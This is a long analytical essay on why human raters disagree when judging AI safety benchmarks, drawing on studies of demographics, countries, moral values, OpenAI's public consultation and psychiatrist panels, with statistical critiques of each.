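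When people scored how harmful they personally found an image, a Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's with probability 0.57, and a woman's was higher than a man's with probability 0.55. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference. These comparisons match raters on their other characteristics and on the topic of the image. Such statistics usually count a tie as half a win for each side, and ties are common because many people choose 0. Out of 100 comparisons, 0.57 could mean that the Black rater scored higher in 37, the White rater scored higher in 23, and the two tied in 40. The average scores were 1.20 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters. Age made almost no difference, with a probability of 0.503 between the youngest and oldest groups.

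The gaps narrowed to 0.53 for ethnicity and 0.52 for gender when people scored how harmful others would find the image. Black and White raters differed more about what they minded themselves than about what they expected others to mind, as one would expect if raters' own position were part of the cause. A form with a single question about harm may therefore exaggerate or hide a gap between groups.

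Rastogi and colleagues also checked whether members of a group agreed with each other more than with outsiders. They divided agreement within the group by agreement with everyone else, so values above 1 suggest a shared outlook. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters, 1.04 for women and 0.98 for men. It was highest, at 1.38, for Black raters aged 18 to 27, but even in that group reliability was only 0.33. Within the broad groups, reliability ranged from 0.23 to 0.27, close to the whole pool's 0.24. A team that used only women or only White raters instead of a mixed pool would see almost as much disagreement.

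Group differences matter more for some images than for others. The researchers repeatedly drew simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared their decisions with those of panels drawn from all other raters. In the "bias" category, which had 450 images, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 images, or about 6%, that the other panels passed. A benchmark's average score could easily hide this difference.

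### Diverse raters and policy-trained raters

The people who submitted DIVE's images to Adversarial Nibbler considered them unsafe. Five professional raters trained in safety policy then judged each image, and the majority vote was "unsafe" for 24% of them. The professionals missed many cases that DIVE's diverse raters flagged, especially cases of bias. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that current safety evaluations may have blind spots.

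The way the researchers chose the images weakens this conclusion. They prioritized images on which opinions had split and, among equally split cases, those where the policy raters' majority had disagreed with the person who submitted the image. Their published counts imply that the policy raters' majority had called about 53% of the original collection unsafe. DIVE therefore contains an unusually large share of images that policy raters had judged safe, and almost any new panel, perhaps even a second panel of policy raters, would have flagged some of them.

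The two sets of raters also had different tasks, since the policy raters applied rules while the diverse raters gave their own opinions. The comparison used the higher of each person's two harm scores. Rastogi and colleagues didn't collect the policy raters' demographics, so they can't tell whether the differences came from training or background.

In DICES, by contrast, the safety expert was stricter than the crowd. The expert chose "unsafe" when the crowd's majority chose "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Together, the two datasets give no reason to think that trained raters are generally more lenient or stricter than the public.

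### The dispute over demographics

POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, seemed to provide clear evidence of group effects. In one task, 262 people each rated the offensiveness of 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. The sample matched the US population in sex, age and race. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.29. Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference between men and women, but Black raters scored the same comments as more offensive than other racial groups did, and people over 60 gave higher scores than middle-aged people. They warned that systems trained on White people's ratings could underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black and Asian people.

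The original model included a separate effect for each comment but not for each rater. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the analysis with and without a separate effect for each rater. The table gives the results for race, with Asian raters as the comparison group.

| Raters | Difference, no rater effects | Standard error | Difference, with rater effects | Standard error |
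|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.183 | 0.045 | +0.187 | 0.160 |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.406 | 0.078 | −0.397 | 0.279 |
| White | −0.105 | 0.038 | −0.099 | 0.135 |

The differences barely changed, but the standard errors more than tripled. A difference usually counts as significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero. The difference for Black raters went from about four standard errors from zero to just over one, and none of the group effects that were significant in the original analysis remained so.

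This happened because 50 ratings from one person are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. Someone who takes offence easily will give high scores to most comments, and a model without rater effects counts each score as fresh evidence that the whole group takes offence easily. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

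The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person after the model accounts for differences between items. With 50 ratings per person and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8. Standard errors for group effects grow by a factor of its square root, about 3.3. For comparing groups, POPQUORN's 13,036 ratings are equivalent to only about 1,200 independent ones. The assumed ρ seems realistic, because the standard error for Black raters grew about 3.6 times in the reanalysis, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.24.

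The reanalysis leaves open whether race matters. With rater effects included, the gap between Black and Asian raters could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to +0.51 points on a five-point scale, a range that includes both no difference and a difference of half a point. The two analyses agree on the size of the gap among these raters but differ on how confidently we can expect the same gap from another 262 people. Pei and Jurgens were too confident, and their sample is too small to settle the question. A representative sample of that size would contain only about 35 Black raters.

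DIVE provides stronger evidence, with well over 100 people in each ethnic group. It describes tests on individual scores and doesn't mention any adjustment for the rater, so it probably overstates the significance of its results too. But after a rough correction with the same ρ of 0.2, the Black–White gap and the gender gap are both still about four standard errors or more from zero. The tiny age difference would no longer be significant. The ethnic and gender gaps are therefore probably real for these images, though small.

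*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) did include rater effects and also found a modest role for demographics. Demographic characteristics accounted for about 8% of the variation in judgements of whether tweets were sexist, and the content of the tweets mattered far more.

### Why some interactions survive

Maurer and colleagues also ran a much broader analysis of POPQUORN and three other datasets, which included hundreds of text features as well as the raters' characteristics. Their method pulled small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they kept only the clear effects. In POPQUORN, these were the effects of five text features and two interactions between text features and rater characteristics. No rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. In the interactions, hateful words raised the scores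 older raters gave more than those younger raters gave, and men and women responded differently to comments that named people.

Interactions are easier to detect because they rely on comparisons within each person. For example, the model tests whether older people react more strongly to hateful words by comparing each rater's scores for comments with many such words and comments with few. A rater's general strictness raises both scores, so it cancels out of the comparison.

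People of the same age probably differ in how strongly they react to hateful words, just as they differ in overall strictness. Maurer and colleagues' model doesn't account for the differences in reaction, partly because the extra calculations weren't feasible. The POPQUORN model took more than four days to run even without them. If these differences are large, the evidence for the age interaction is weaker than it looks.

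Some interactions also arise by chance from which raters received which texts. In the model of a hate speech dataset, Hindu raters responded differently to texts full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues traced this to chance, because more Hindu raters happened to receive such texts and tended to judge them not hateful. In D3CODE, an international dataset, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both of two similar halves of the rater pool. One of these was the effect of concern for protecting vulnerable people on ratings.

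Interactions that replicate, or that researchers predicted in advance, deserve more trust. Overall, the results fit the idea that raters' position affects how they judge particular content more than it makes whole groups strict or lenient.

### From group averages to individuals

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) examines the error of inferring how an individual behaves from the average of a group, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy. For example, if 60% of women and 50% of men call a reply harmful, someone who assumes that any given woman finds it harmful will be wrong 40% of the time.

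Researchers trained a model to predict which comments each of 5,002 people would label toxic. The model had a separate component for each person, and the researchers then added components shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. Using the real categories did not significantly improve the predictions for any group.

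However, the model had already learned from about 22 ratings by each person, so the experiment shows only that group membership added nothing useful to a personal record, at least in this model. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that a group average could still be a reasonable first guess for a rater with no record. They also expect group membership to matter more when the comments are about that group, and cite evidence that LGBTQ people tend to find homophobic content more toxic.

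Other models do seem to benefit from demographic information. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sends each rating through different parts of the network according to the rater's demographics. It did especially well on datasets with a lot of disagreement. This is compatible with Orlikowski and colleagues' result, because the value of a group label depends on the content, the model's design and what other information the model has about the person.

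Researchers can also group raters by how they vote, which avoids assuming that people of the same age or ethnicity think alike. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) clustered raters who agreed with one another, using 40 datasets in 18 languages. Models trained on the clusters outperformed those trained on majority labels or on each rater separately. But the researchers scored their models against majority labels, which is an odd test of whether a method preserves minority views. Clustering also can't show who is missing from the pool.

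Some researchers try to fill such gaps by telling an LLM judge to answer as a member of a group. This risks the ecological fallacy, since the prompt gives the judge only the group label. Mohammadi and colleagues found that simple instructions of this kind often failed to bring the model's ratings closer to human ratings and sometimes moved them further away.

Rastogi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a small open model, whose correlation with human scores rose from 0.02 to 0.23 when the prompt described a demographic group. But in their published prompts, the version with demographics also explains that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe, while the version without them only asks for a score from 0 to 4. Some or all of the improvement could come from that explanation. A fair test would explain the scale in both prompts, and also try describing the wrong group to see whether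 the correlation falls.

### Contested items and discarded raters

Many datasets contain unusually many items that divide people, because researchers select for them. In the original Adversarial Nibbler collection, about half the images had five or six "unsafe" votes out of six, counting the submitter's, compared with only 11% in DIVE. Pei and Jurgens chose more comments of middling offensiveness, where they expected a rater's background to matter most. The DICES conversations all come from attempts to provoke the chatbot.

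Leaving out the obvious cases is a sensible way to study disagreement, because raters mostly agree on them. But it lowers agreement coefficients even if people behave exactly as they would on ordinary items. Reliability depends on how much the items differ compared with how much the raters do. Suppose real differences between items contribute a variance of 1.0 and everything else contributes another 1.0. Reliability is then 1.0 / 2.0, or 0.5. If a team drops the obvious cases and keeps the middling ones, the variance between items might fall to 0.3. Reliability would then be 0.3 / 1.3, or 0.23, although no rater had changed. DIVE's coefficient of 0.24 therefore doesn't measure how much people disagree about AI-generated images in general.

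Selection can exaggerate group gaps in the same way. If two groups differ by 20 percentage points on contested replies and by 2 points on all others, a benchmark made up of contested replies will show a 20-point gap. But if contested replies are only 5% of a chatbot's output, the gap in ordinary use is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9 points. A team can calculate this only if it also rates a random sample of ordinary replies and records how often each kind occurs.

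Quality checks on raters can remove sincere disagreement from the data. Homan and colleagues' dataset excludes 31 people as unreliable, and one warning sign was disagreeing with others unusually often. Rastogi and colleagues flagged people who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. In both cases someone reviewed the flagged raters before excluding them, which reduces the risk of excluding sincere raters. Still, the second check would have flagged a person who sincerely found most of the images harmless, but not someone who found most of them harmful. It would be better to publish the results with and without the excluded raters.

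### Recruiting raters and reporting group scores

Differences between groups justify recruiting a varied pool, particularly when the items concern some people more than others. But people within each group disagree so much that a few recruits can't represent it. If a panel of five has one Black member, that person's answer mostly reflects their own views.

To measure a group's average, a team needs more people, because extra ratings from the same people add little. With ρ at 0.2, 50 ratings from one person provide as much information about the group as 4.6 independent ratings, and no number of further ratings can raise this above 5. If a team can afford 5,000 ratings, having 100 people rate 50 items each yields the equivalent of about 460 independent ratings, while having 500 people rate 10 items each yields nearly 1,800. Homan and colleagues likewise suggest giving each rater fewer items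 when money is short, so that more people can rate each item. However, having only ten ratings per person makes it harder to spot careless work or learn an individual's tastes.

The mix of raters should depend on what the team wants to report. DIVE's equal-sized groups are good for comparing groups, but their combined average doesn't represent any country's population. A representative sample like POPQUORN's gives a better national average but includes few people from small groups. A team that wants both can recruit extra people from small groups, then weight each group by its share of the population in the overall score. It should publish those weights, since the mix of raters can affect which model ranks first.

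When a benchmark reports separate scores for groups, it should include margins of error based on the number of people as well as the number of ratings. It should also show how much people within each group disagreed. Otherwise, readers could take "Women rated 12% of replies harmful and men 9%" to mean that women and men hold distinct views, even if members of each group disagree with each other nearly as much as with the other group.

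A gap on a particular item is a reason to look more closely. For the lynching-tree conversation, the team could separate expertise from stakeholder position by explaining the history of lynching to all the raters and asking them again. If the gap remained, the team could ask the Black raters what they objected to. Whether the reply should count as unsafe would still depend on whom the benchmark is meant to protect, and the team has to state and defend that choice.

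Demographic categories need care because researchers often take them from recruitment platforms. DIVE's "East Asian" group includes people whom the platform lists as Middle Eastern. Its oldest age group starts at 44 and has no upper limit, so it would include both a 50-year-old daughter and her 80-year-old father. DIVE's age comparison could not show a gap between their generations, however many people took part. For the care-home reply, a team would learn more by recruiting people who care for a parent, people who expect to need care soon, and people in neither group.

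## Surveys across countries, cultures and moral outlooks

In cultures where a care home is seen as an ordinary service, raters may object only to the daughter's lie. Raters may object to the whole plan if their culture sees moving a parent out of the family as abandoning him, and then even an honest version of the chatbot's reply would trouble them. Researchers can't see this difference if all their raters come from one country, so they have begun to give the same items to people in many countries, and sometimes to measure those people's moral values as well.

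### Offensive comments in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 4,554 social media comments. Each person scored about 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each of eight regions, such as Latin America and the "Sinosphere" (China and some of its neighbours), scored each comment. Half of the raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive" (rude or vulgar language that uses hurtful words to insult a person or group), and the others used their own.

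Afterwards, everyone answered a questionnaire with 36 statements about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. The researchers sorted people with similar answers into six moral clusters. They then checked whether people agreed more with others in their cluster or with others in their region.

| Grouping | Reliability within groups | Average | Ratio to agreement with outsiders | Average |
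|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.00 to 1.36 | 1.18 |
| Six moral clusters | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.75 to 1.46 | 1.05 |

As in DIVE, a ratio above 1 means that members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. Region was the more dependable way to group raters, since six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, compared with one of the six moral clusters. That cluster had the highest ratio of all, but the paper describes its members in one place as people who endorsed the moral statements and in another as people who didn't. In the cluster that endorsed the statements least, people agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

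Neither grouping explains much of the disagreement, because a reliability of 0.12 is close to chance. Reliability is low partly because the researchers drew half of the comments from those likely to divide people. But the same team's earlier analysis of these ratings, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions.

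Average ratings still differed between regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters in the Arab countries averaged 1.19 and those in Latin America 1.13, while those in Oceania and the Sinosphere averaged 0.80. Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Some of these gaps may come from single countries rather than whole regions. China had the lowest average of any country, below 0.6. More than two thirds of its raters were between 30 and 50, an age group that made up less than half of every other country's pool.

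The supplied definition seems to have changed little. Davani and colleagues measured regional differences with an F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them. It was 15.22 among people who saw the definition and 18.95 among those who did not. By a rough calculation, F statistics of this size can easily differ by four points between samples, so the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also uses average scores, so it doesn't show whether the definition made people agree more about particular comments. A short definition didn't help in Röttger and colleagues' experiment either.

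Three people per region are too few to show how people there view any one comment. For example, Davani and colleagues list a comment about transgender athletes that the majority found offensive in four regions and inoffensive in the other four. If people everywhere were evenly divided about a comment, panels of three would split the regions four to four 27% of the time. A collection of more than 4,500 comments should therefore contain many such splits even if the regions didn't differ at all.

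All the comments were in English, and the researchers accepted only people who said they read and wrote English well. This probably makes the countries look more alike than they are, since fluent English readers in Egypt or Vietnam are likely to have more contact with English-language media than most people there. Insults that matter mainly in Brazil or Japan would also rarely appear in an English dataset.

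Raters outside North America, Oceania and Western Europe may also have scored comments that they only half understood. Raters could choose "I do not understand this message", and those in these three regions did so most often, for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Americans and Australians are unlikely to understand English worse than other people, so the difference may partly reflect how willing raters were to admit confusion.

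### American and Chinese raters, and the judge that sides with one of them

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents VOIR DIRE, a benchmark in which two groups of raters each agree among themselves but not with the other group. It has 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion or architecture, arranged in pairs that match an American image with a mainland Chinese one, such as a celebratory meal from each country. Raters answer an evaluative question about each image on a five-point scale. The five American and five Chinese raters were all familiar with both cultures.

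Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese raters. But the two groups' scores were nearly uncorrelated (−0.12). They differed by an average of 1.77 points per image, and by 2.89 points on images of Chinese food.

The correlation between the American and Chinese raters' scores was negative across the whole set of images mainly because each group preferred images from its own country. The Americans scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, while the Chinese raters scored American images 0.85 points lower. Within each type of image, such as Chinese food, the correlation was weakly positive, between 0.04 and 0.39.

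Ten people are too few to represent two countries, and Lee and colleagues deliberately included images that would split the groups, so the results don't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree. They are more useful for showing what happens when a team validates an LLM judge against a mixed pool of raters.

Suppose the American group gives a convenience-store meal in China a 1 and the Chinese group gives it a 4. Averaging the scores produces 2.5, which reflects neither group's view, and a judge that answers "3" to everything will look fairly accurate. If the team uses only one group as its standard, a judge that answers "4" will be badly wrong if that group is the American one and exactly right if it is the Chinese one.

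Lee and colleagues tested six models as judges. On Chinese images, the models' scores differed from the American group's by 1.83 points on average and from the Chinese group's by 0.94. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so they tended to match whichever group gave higher scores, which on these images was usually the Chinese group. Whether an American or a Chinese company had developed the model made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

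The usual safeguard is to check that a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That check doesn't work here, because the best judge passes it easily just by agreeing with one of the two groups of people. Its weighted kappa was 0.27 with the group it matched better, while kappa between the two groups was below zero.

Prompting doesn't fully solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues told the models to answer as an American, five of the six were still closer to the Chinese group on Chinese images. After seeing five rated examples, the models gave more 5s but not more 1s or 2s, whichever group had rated the examples. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately, which takes almost no extra work once a team has both sets of ratings.

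Running the same model in another language is also a poor substitute for asking people who speak that language. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected the morals people drew from stories in 14 combinations of language and culture. People liked the morals written by models such as GPT-4o, but these varied much less across languages than people's did and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values.

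*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) covered more countries with fewer people in each. Sixty raters, five in each of 12 countries, read short scenes and decided whether an AI was showing behaviour such as implicit stereotyping. When a scene invoked a stereotype, raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria saw bias, while majorities elsewhere saw partial bias or none. The majority in every country gave the same answer on only one of 11 questions. But five people are a very small national sample. A language model also wrote the scenes and adapted them to local settings, so some differences may come from the scenes rather than the raters.

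The LLM judges in this study agreed most with people in countries such as Nigeria, where people also agreed most with one another. A judge's low score in another country may therefore reflect disagreement among people there, and not necessarily a lack of knowledge about the country.

### Values, conventions or the scale?

Two countries' scores can differ because people weigh moral values differently, know different facts, follow different conventions, or use the scale differently. Most surveys can't separate these causes, since each person scores each item once. A team can learn more by changing one detail of an item and measuring how far the scores move.

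Suppose raters in three countries score two versions of the care-home reply for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. The versions differ in whether the daughter had promised her father that he would never go into a home. The scores are invented.

| Country | Promise made | No promise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

In a survey that used only the original reply, B and C would look identical, one point below A. But raters in B care about the promise as much as those in A do, and just give lower scores overall. Raters in C hardly react to the promise. They may put the father's comfort above it, which would be a difference in moral priorities, or they may assume that nobody takes such promises literally, which is a convention. To check, the team could tell everyone that this father did take it literally and ask again. If the difference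 in C rises towards 1.0, a convention explains the gap, but if it stays at 0.2, a difference in values is more likely.

B's scores may be lower because people there mind deception less, or just because they avoid high numbers. To find out, the team could add a few replies that almost anyone would consider extremely harmful, such as one that encourages a child to drink bleach. If raters in B give these a 3 and raters in A give them a 4, the two groups probably use the scale differently. The check questions in D3CODE were all plainly inoffensive, so they test only the bottom of the scale. VOIR DIRE has "anchor" images, but Lee and colleagues chose them because the two groups' scores agreed, so they can't show whether the groups use the scale in the same way.

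Subtracting each country's average score removes differences between countries in how people use the rating scale, but also real differences in how easily they take offence. Asking people to rank several answers avoids numerical scores, but a ranking can't show whether someone finds all the answers acceptable or all of them harmful.

Conventions are easier to isolate, because a team can tell raters what the convention is. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three people judged whether models' responses matched a documented local norm. They agreed with two LLM judges on about 86% of labels, with a kappa of 0.72 to 0.73. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), where answers depend on cultural knowledge but can be right or wrong, kappa between judges and people was similar, at about 0.8, although the judges rejected more than a quarter of the valid alternative answers. By contrast, *LLM Judges Inconsistently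 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found particularly weak agreement between judges when they rated cultural sensitivity itself.

These studies used different items, so they don't prove that stating a norm improves agreement, but detailed guidelines did improve it in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. As in that experiment, raters can apply a norm without approving of it.

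VOIR DIRE tests knowledge in a more limited way, by asking raters how American or Chinese each image looks. The two groups gave very similar answers, so a failure to recognise the scene doesn't explain their disagreement. But raters can recognise a Chinese convenience store without knowing what its food is like. Lee and colleagues give the example that Americans associate convenience-store food with poor quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. If both groups are right about the shops they know, one can give a low score and the other a high score by applying the same standard to different facts.

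The best evidence on moral priorities comes from the D3CODE questionnaire. Davani and colleagues found that raters who scored one point higher on care than their country's average gave offensiveness ratings 0.14 points higher. The increase for purity was 0.05 points. Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis also found an effect of concern for vulnerable people in both halves of the rater pool, so the link with care is probably real.

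Care explains only a little of the gap between regions, though. Raters in the Arab countries scored comments 0.39 points higher than those in Oceania. If the figure of 0.14 per point of care also holds between regions, their average care scores would have to differ by about 2.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5 to account for the whole gap. The actual difference was much smaller, since most people everywhere scored high on care.

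Even within countries, the link between care scores and offensiveness ratings could partly reflect how people use scales. Someone who tends to pick high numbers will score high on care and rate comments as more offensive. The same habit could have shaped the moral clusters, because one cluster agreed more than the others with statements about all six values and another agreed less with most of them. A questionnaire that made people choose between values such as loyalty and equal treatment would reduce this problem.

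Disagreement caused by unclear texts can also look like moral conflict. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) used existing datasets to study disagreement about which moral values a text expresses. Features of the text, above all its complexity, explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement in one dataset, 10% in another and 18% in a third. The remaining variation isn't necessarily moral, since it includes carelessness and everything else the researchers didn't measure. Raters who share the same values can also disagree about which values a text expresses.

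### OpenAI's public consultation

Developers have to choose how a model behaves even when people's values conflict. OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should act. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their views in their own language. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

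The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure depends on how one model interpreted a document that leaves a lot open, so it doesn't mean that 80% of people approve of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that training on human preferences probably influenced the model's interpretation, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and more prompts about sexual content would probably have lowered the figure.

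OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the consultation, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a particular politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

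OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had considerable support, according to both this summary and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI was open to this in principle but postponed it pending more research on safeguards.

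OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about political content, because a person comparing four answers sees one message and can't easily judge what would happen if a campaign sent a million different ones. But the change it adopted mostly clarified an existing rule, and it kept its own policy on two points where many participants disagreed. It also never showed participants its final proposals, so they could not correct any misunderstandings of their views.

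Public input was less likely to change rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published two months later, users and developers can override lower-level defaults but not root-level rules. The public therefore had least influence over the rules that apply to everyone, where moral conflict is hardest to avoid, and most influence over behaviour that people could often change for themselves.

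*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, shows more clearly why participants disagreed. It includes the criteria that the same participants had written or rated for 986 prompts, about 15 per prompt. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria were to include Islamic context, while others were to avoid any moral or religious commentary that the user hadn't asked for.

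The full version of CoVal keeps both demands. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria, and for this prompt it leaves religion out. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. In a test, the two versions ranked pairs of new answers in the same order about 90% of the time, so removing the conflicts seems to have made little difference. However, the new answers were all rewrites of the one participants had liked best, and the two versions might differ more on answers that take opposite sides.

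### What a benchmark can do about a moral conflict

Suppose a team has ruled out differences in scale use and convention, and people in country A still give the promise to the father much more weight than people in country C do. The team could build a separate benchmark for each country, report the full range of answers, or choose one rule for everybody.

National benchmarks would keep developers from applying one country's standards to everyone in another. They could also cover different topics in each country. When Ayad and colleagues tested models for political bias without mentioning a country, the tests concentrated on American divisions between conservatives and progressives. Tests set in non-Western countries covered religion and colonial history instead, topics that a translated American benchmark would miss.

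But a national majority can be as unfair to a minority as a global one. If most raters in a country find any friendly mention of gay people offensive, a benchmark based on their votes will reward models that avoid the subject. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by cultural values can conflict with fair treatment of marginalised groups within a society. A national score would also hide much of the variation in their data, where individuals accounted for more than ten times as much of it as countries and regions combined. National benchmarks make most sense for conventions, such as how to address an older stranger, because these have a local answer that local people know.

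Reporting the full distribution avoids choosing one group's judgment over another's. Readers can see that, say, 70% of raters in A and 30% in C called the reply harmful, and they can reweight the answers for their own users. A single ranking of models can conceal such differences. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large disagreement between rater populations on individual items, which small leaderboards hid. Estimating distributions requires more raters per item than the three per region in D3CODE or the five per country in CuBEs.

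However, a developer can't work out from a distribution alone what the chatbot should do. An LLM judge can usefully report that half of people would object to a reply. But a chatbot that gave the daughter a script for the lie half the time and refused the other half would match public opinion while leaving the advice she got to luck. One answer can't always satisfy everybody either, as the conflicting criteria in CoVal show. Publishing the distribution can also make a prejudice look like one reasonable option among several because many people share it.

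If developers are meant to follow the benchmark, somebody has to choose a rule. The team could write "count deception as harm" into its guidelines and have raters apply it, which would give the score a clear meaning. People who lose an argument may accept the result if they had a fair hearing and know the reasons. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) point to theories of deliberative democracy that say people should handle moral disagreement by respecting each other and giving reasons, without being forced into consensus.

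This approach may itself be unfair, or have less authority than it appears to have. The public gave input, but OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to adopt. OpenAI itself lists legitimacy among its concerns. The procedure would be more convincing if the organisers said beforehand which rules were open to change, showed participants the draft, and published a reason for each proposal they rejected. This would take longer, and people could still reasonably ask why 1,000 participants, or a panel in one country, should decide for everyone else.

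A team can choose a rule and still publish the distribution. For the care-home reply, the team could count deception as harm, explain who made that choice and why, and report what share of raters in each country disagreed with it. A reader who thinks the rule is wrong could then recalculate the score. The people who help choose the rule should include some who might one day be in the father's position, and probably an advocate for those who already are, because someone with advanced dementia can't easily answer a survey.

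## Panels of experts who rate the same answers

A team that can't settle the care-home dispute by surveying the public might turn to people who know more about dementia, such as geriatric nurses or psychiatrists. Experts sometimes agree with each other more than non-experts do. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), experts who judged whether comments targeted people had a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.36 for crowd workers.

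But agreement among experts depends heavily on the question. The "domain experts" for *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of YouTube videos, were ten students of communication and digital media. They agreed 87% of the time about addictive harms and 59% of the time about hate and harassment. High agreement can also mislead. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while sharing the same biases.

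### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The most detailed study of experts who disagree about AI safety comes from mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. Some users described their symptoms openly and others only hinted at them. For example, one message about drinking mentions hangovers, while another mentions only an after-work routine that has become more "elaborate". GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, producing 360 answers.

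Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. They then separately rated all the answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the reliability of a single rater's scores (absolute-agreement ICC) and each psychiatrist's average score.

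| Factor | Reliability | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
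| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

With all factors pooled, reliability was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. Researchers commonly call reliability below 0.40 poor.

Part of the reason may be that the answers were quite similar, which lowers reliability no matter who the raters are. Average harm scores were around 4 or higher, meaning the psychiatrists considered most answers fairly safe.

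Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three ratings typically lay from their average. The distance was greatest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points), supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598) or supporting self-harm (0.566). It was smallest for answers that risked punishing behaviour linked to ADHD (0.461). The paper's summary puts suicide and self-harm first, although the distance was slightly greater for hallucinations.

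These gaps are small, and each type of risk had only 36 answers. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but those two types are near opposite ends of a list of ten. A gap that wide between extremes occurs by chance more often than the p-value indicates.

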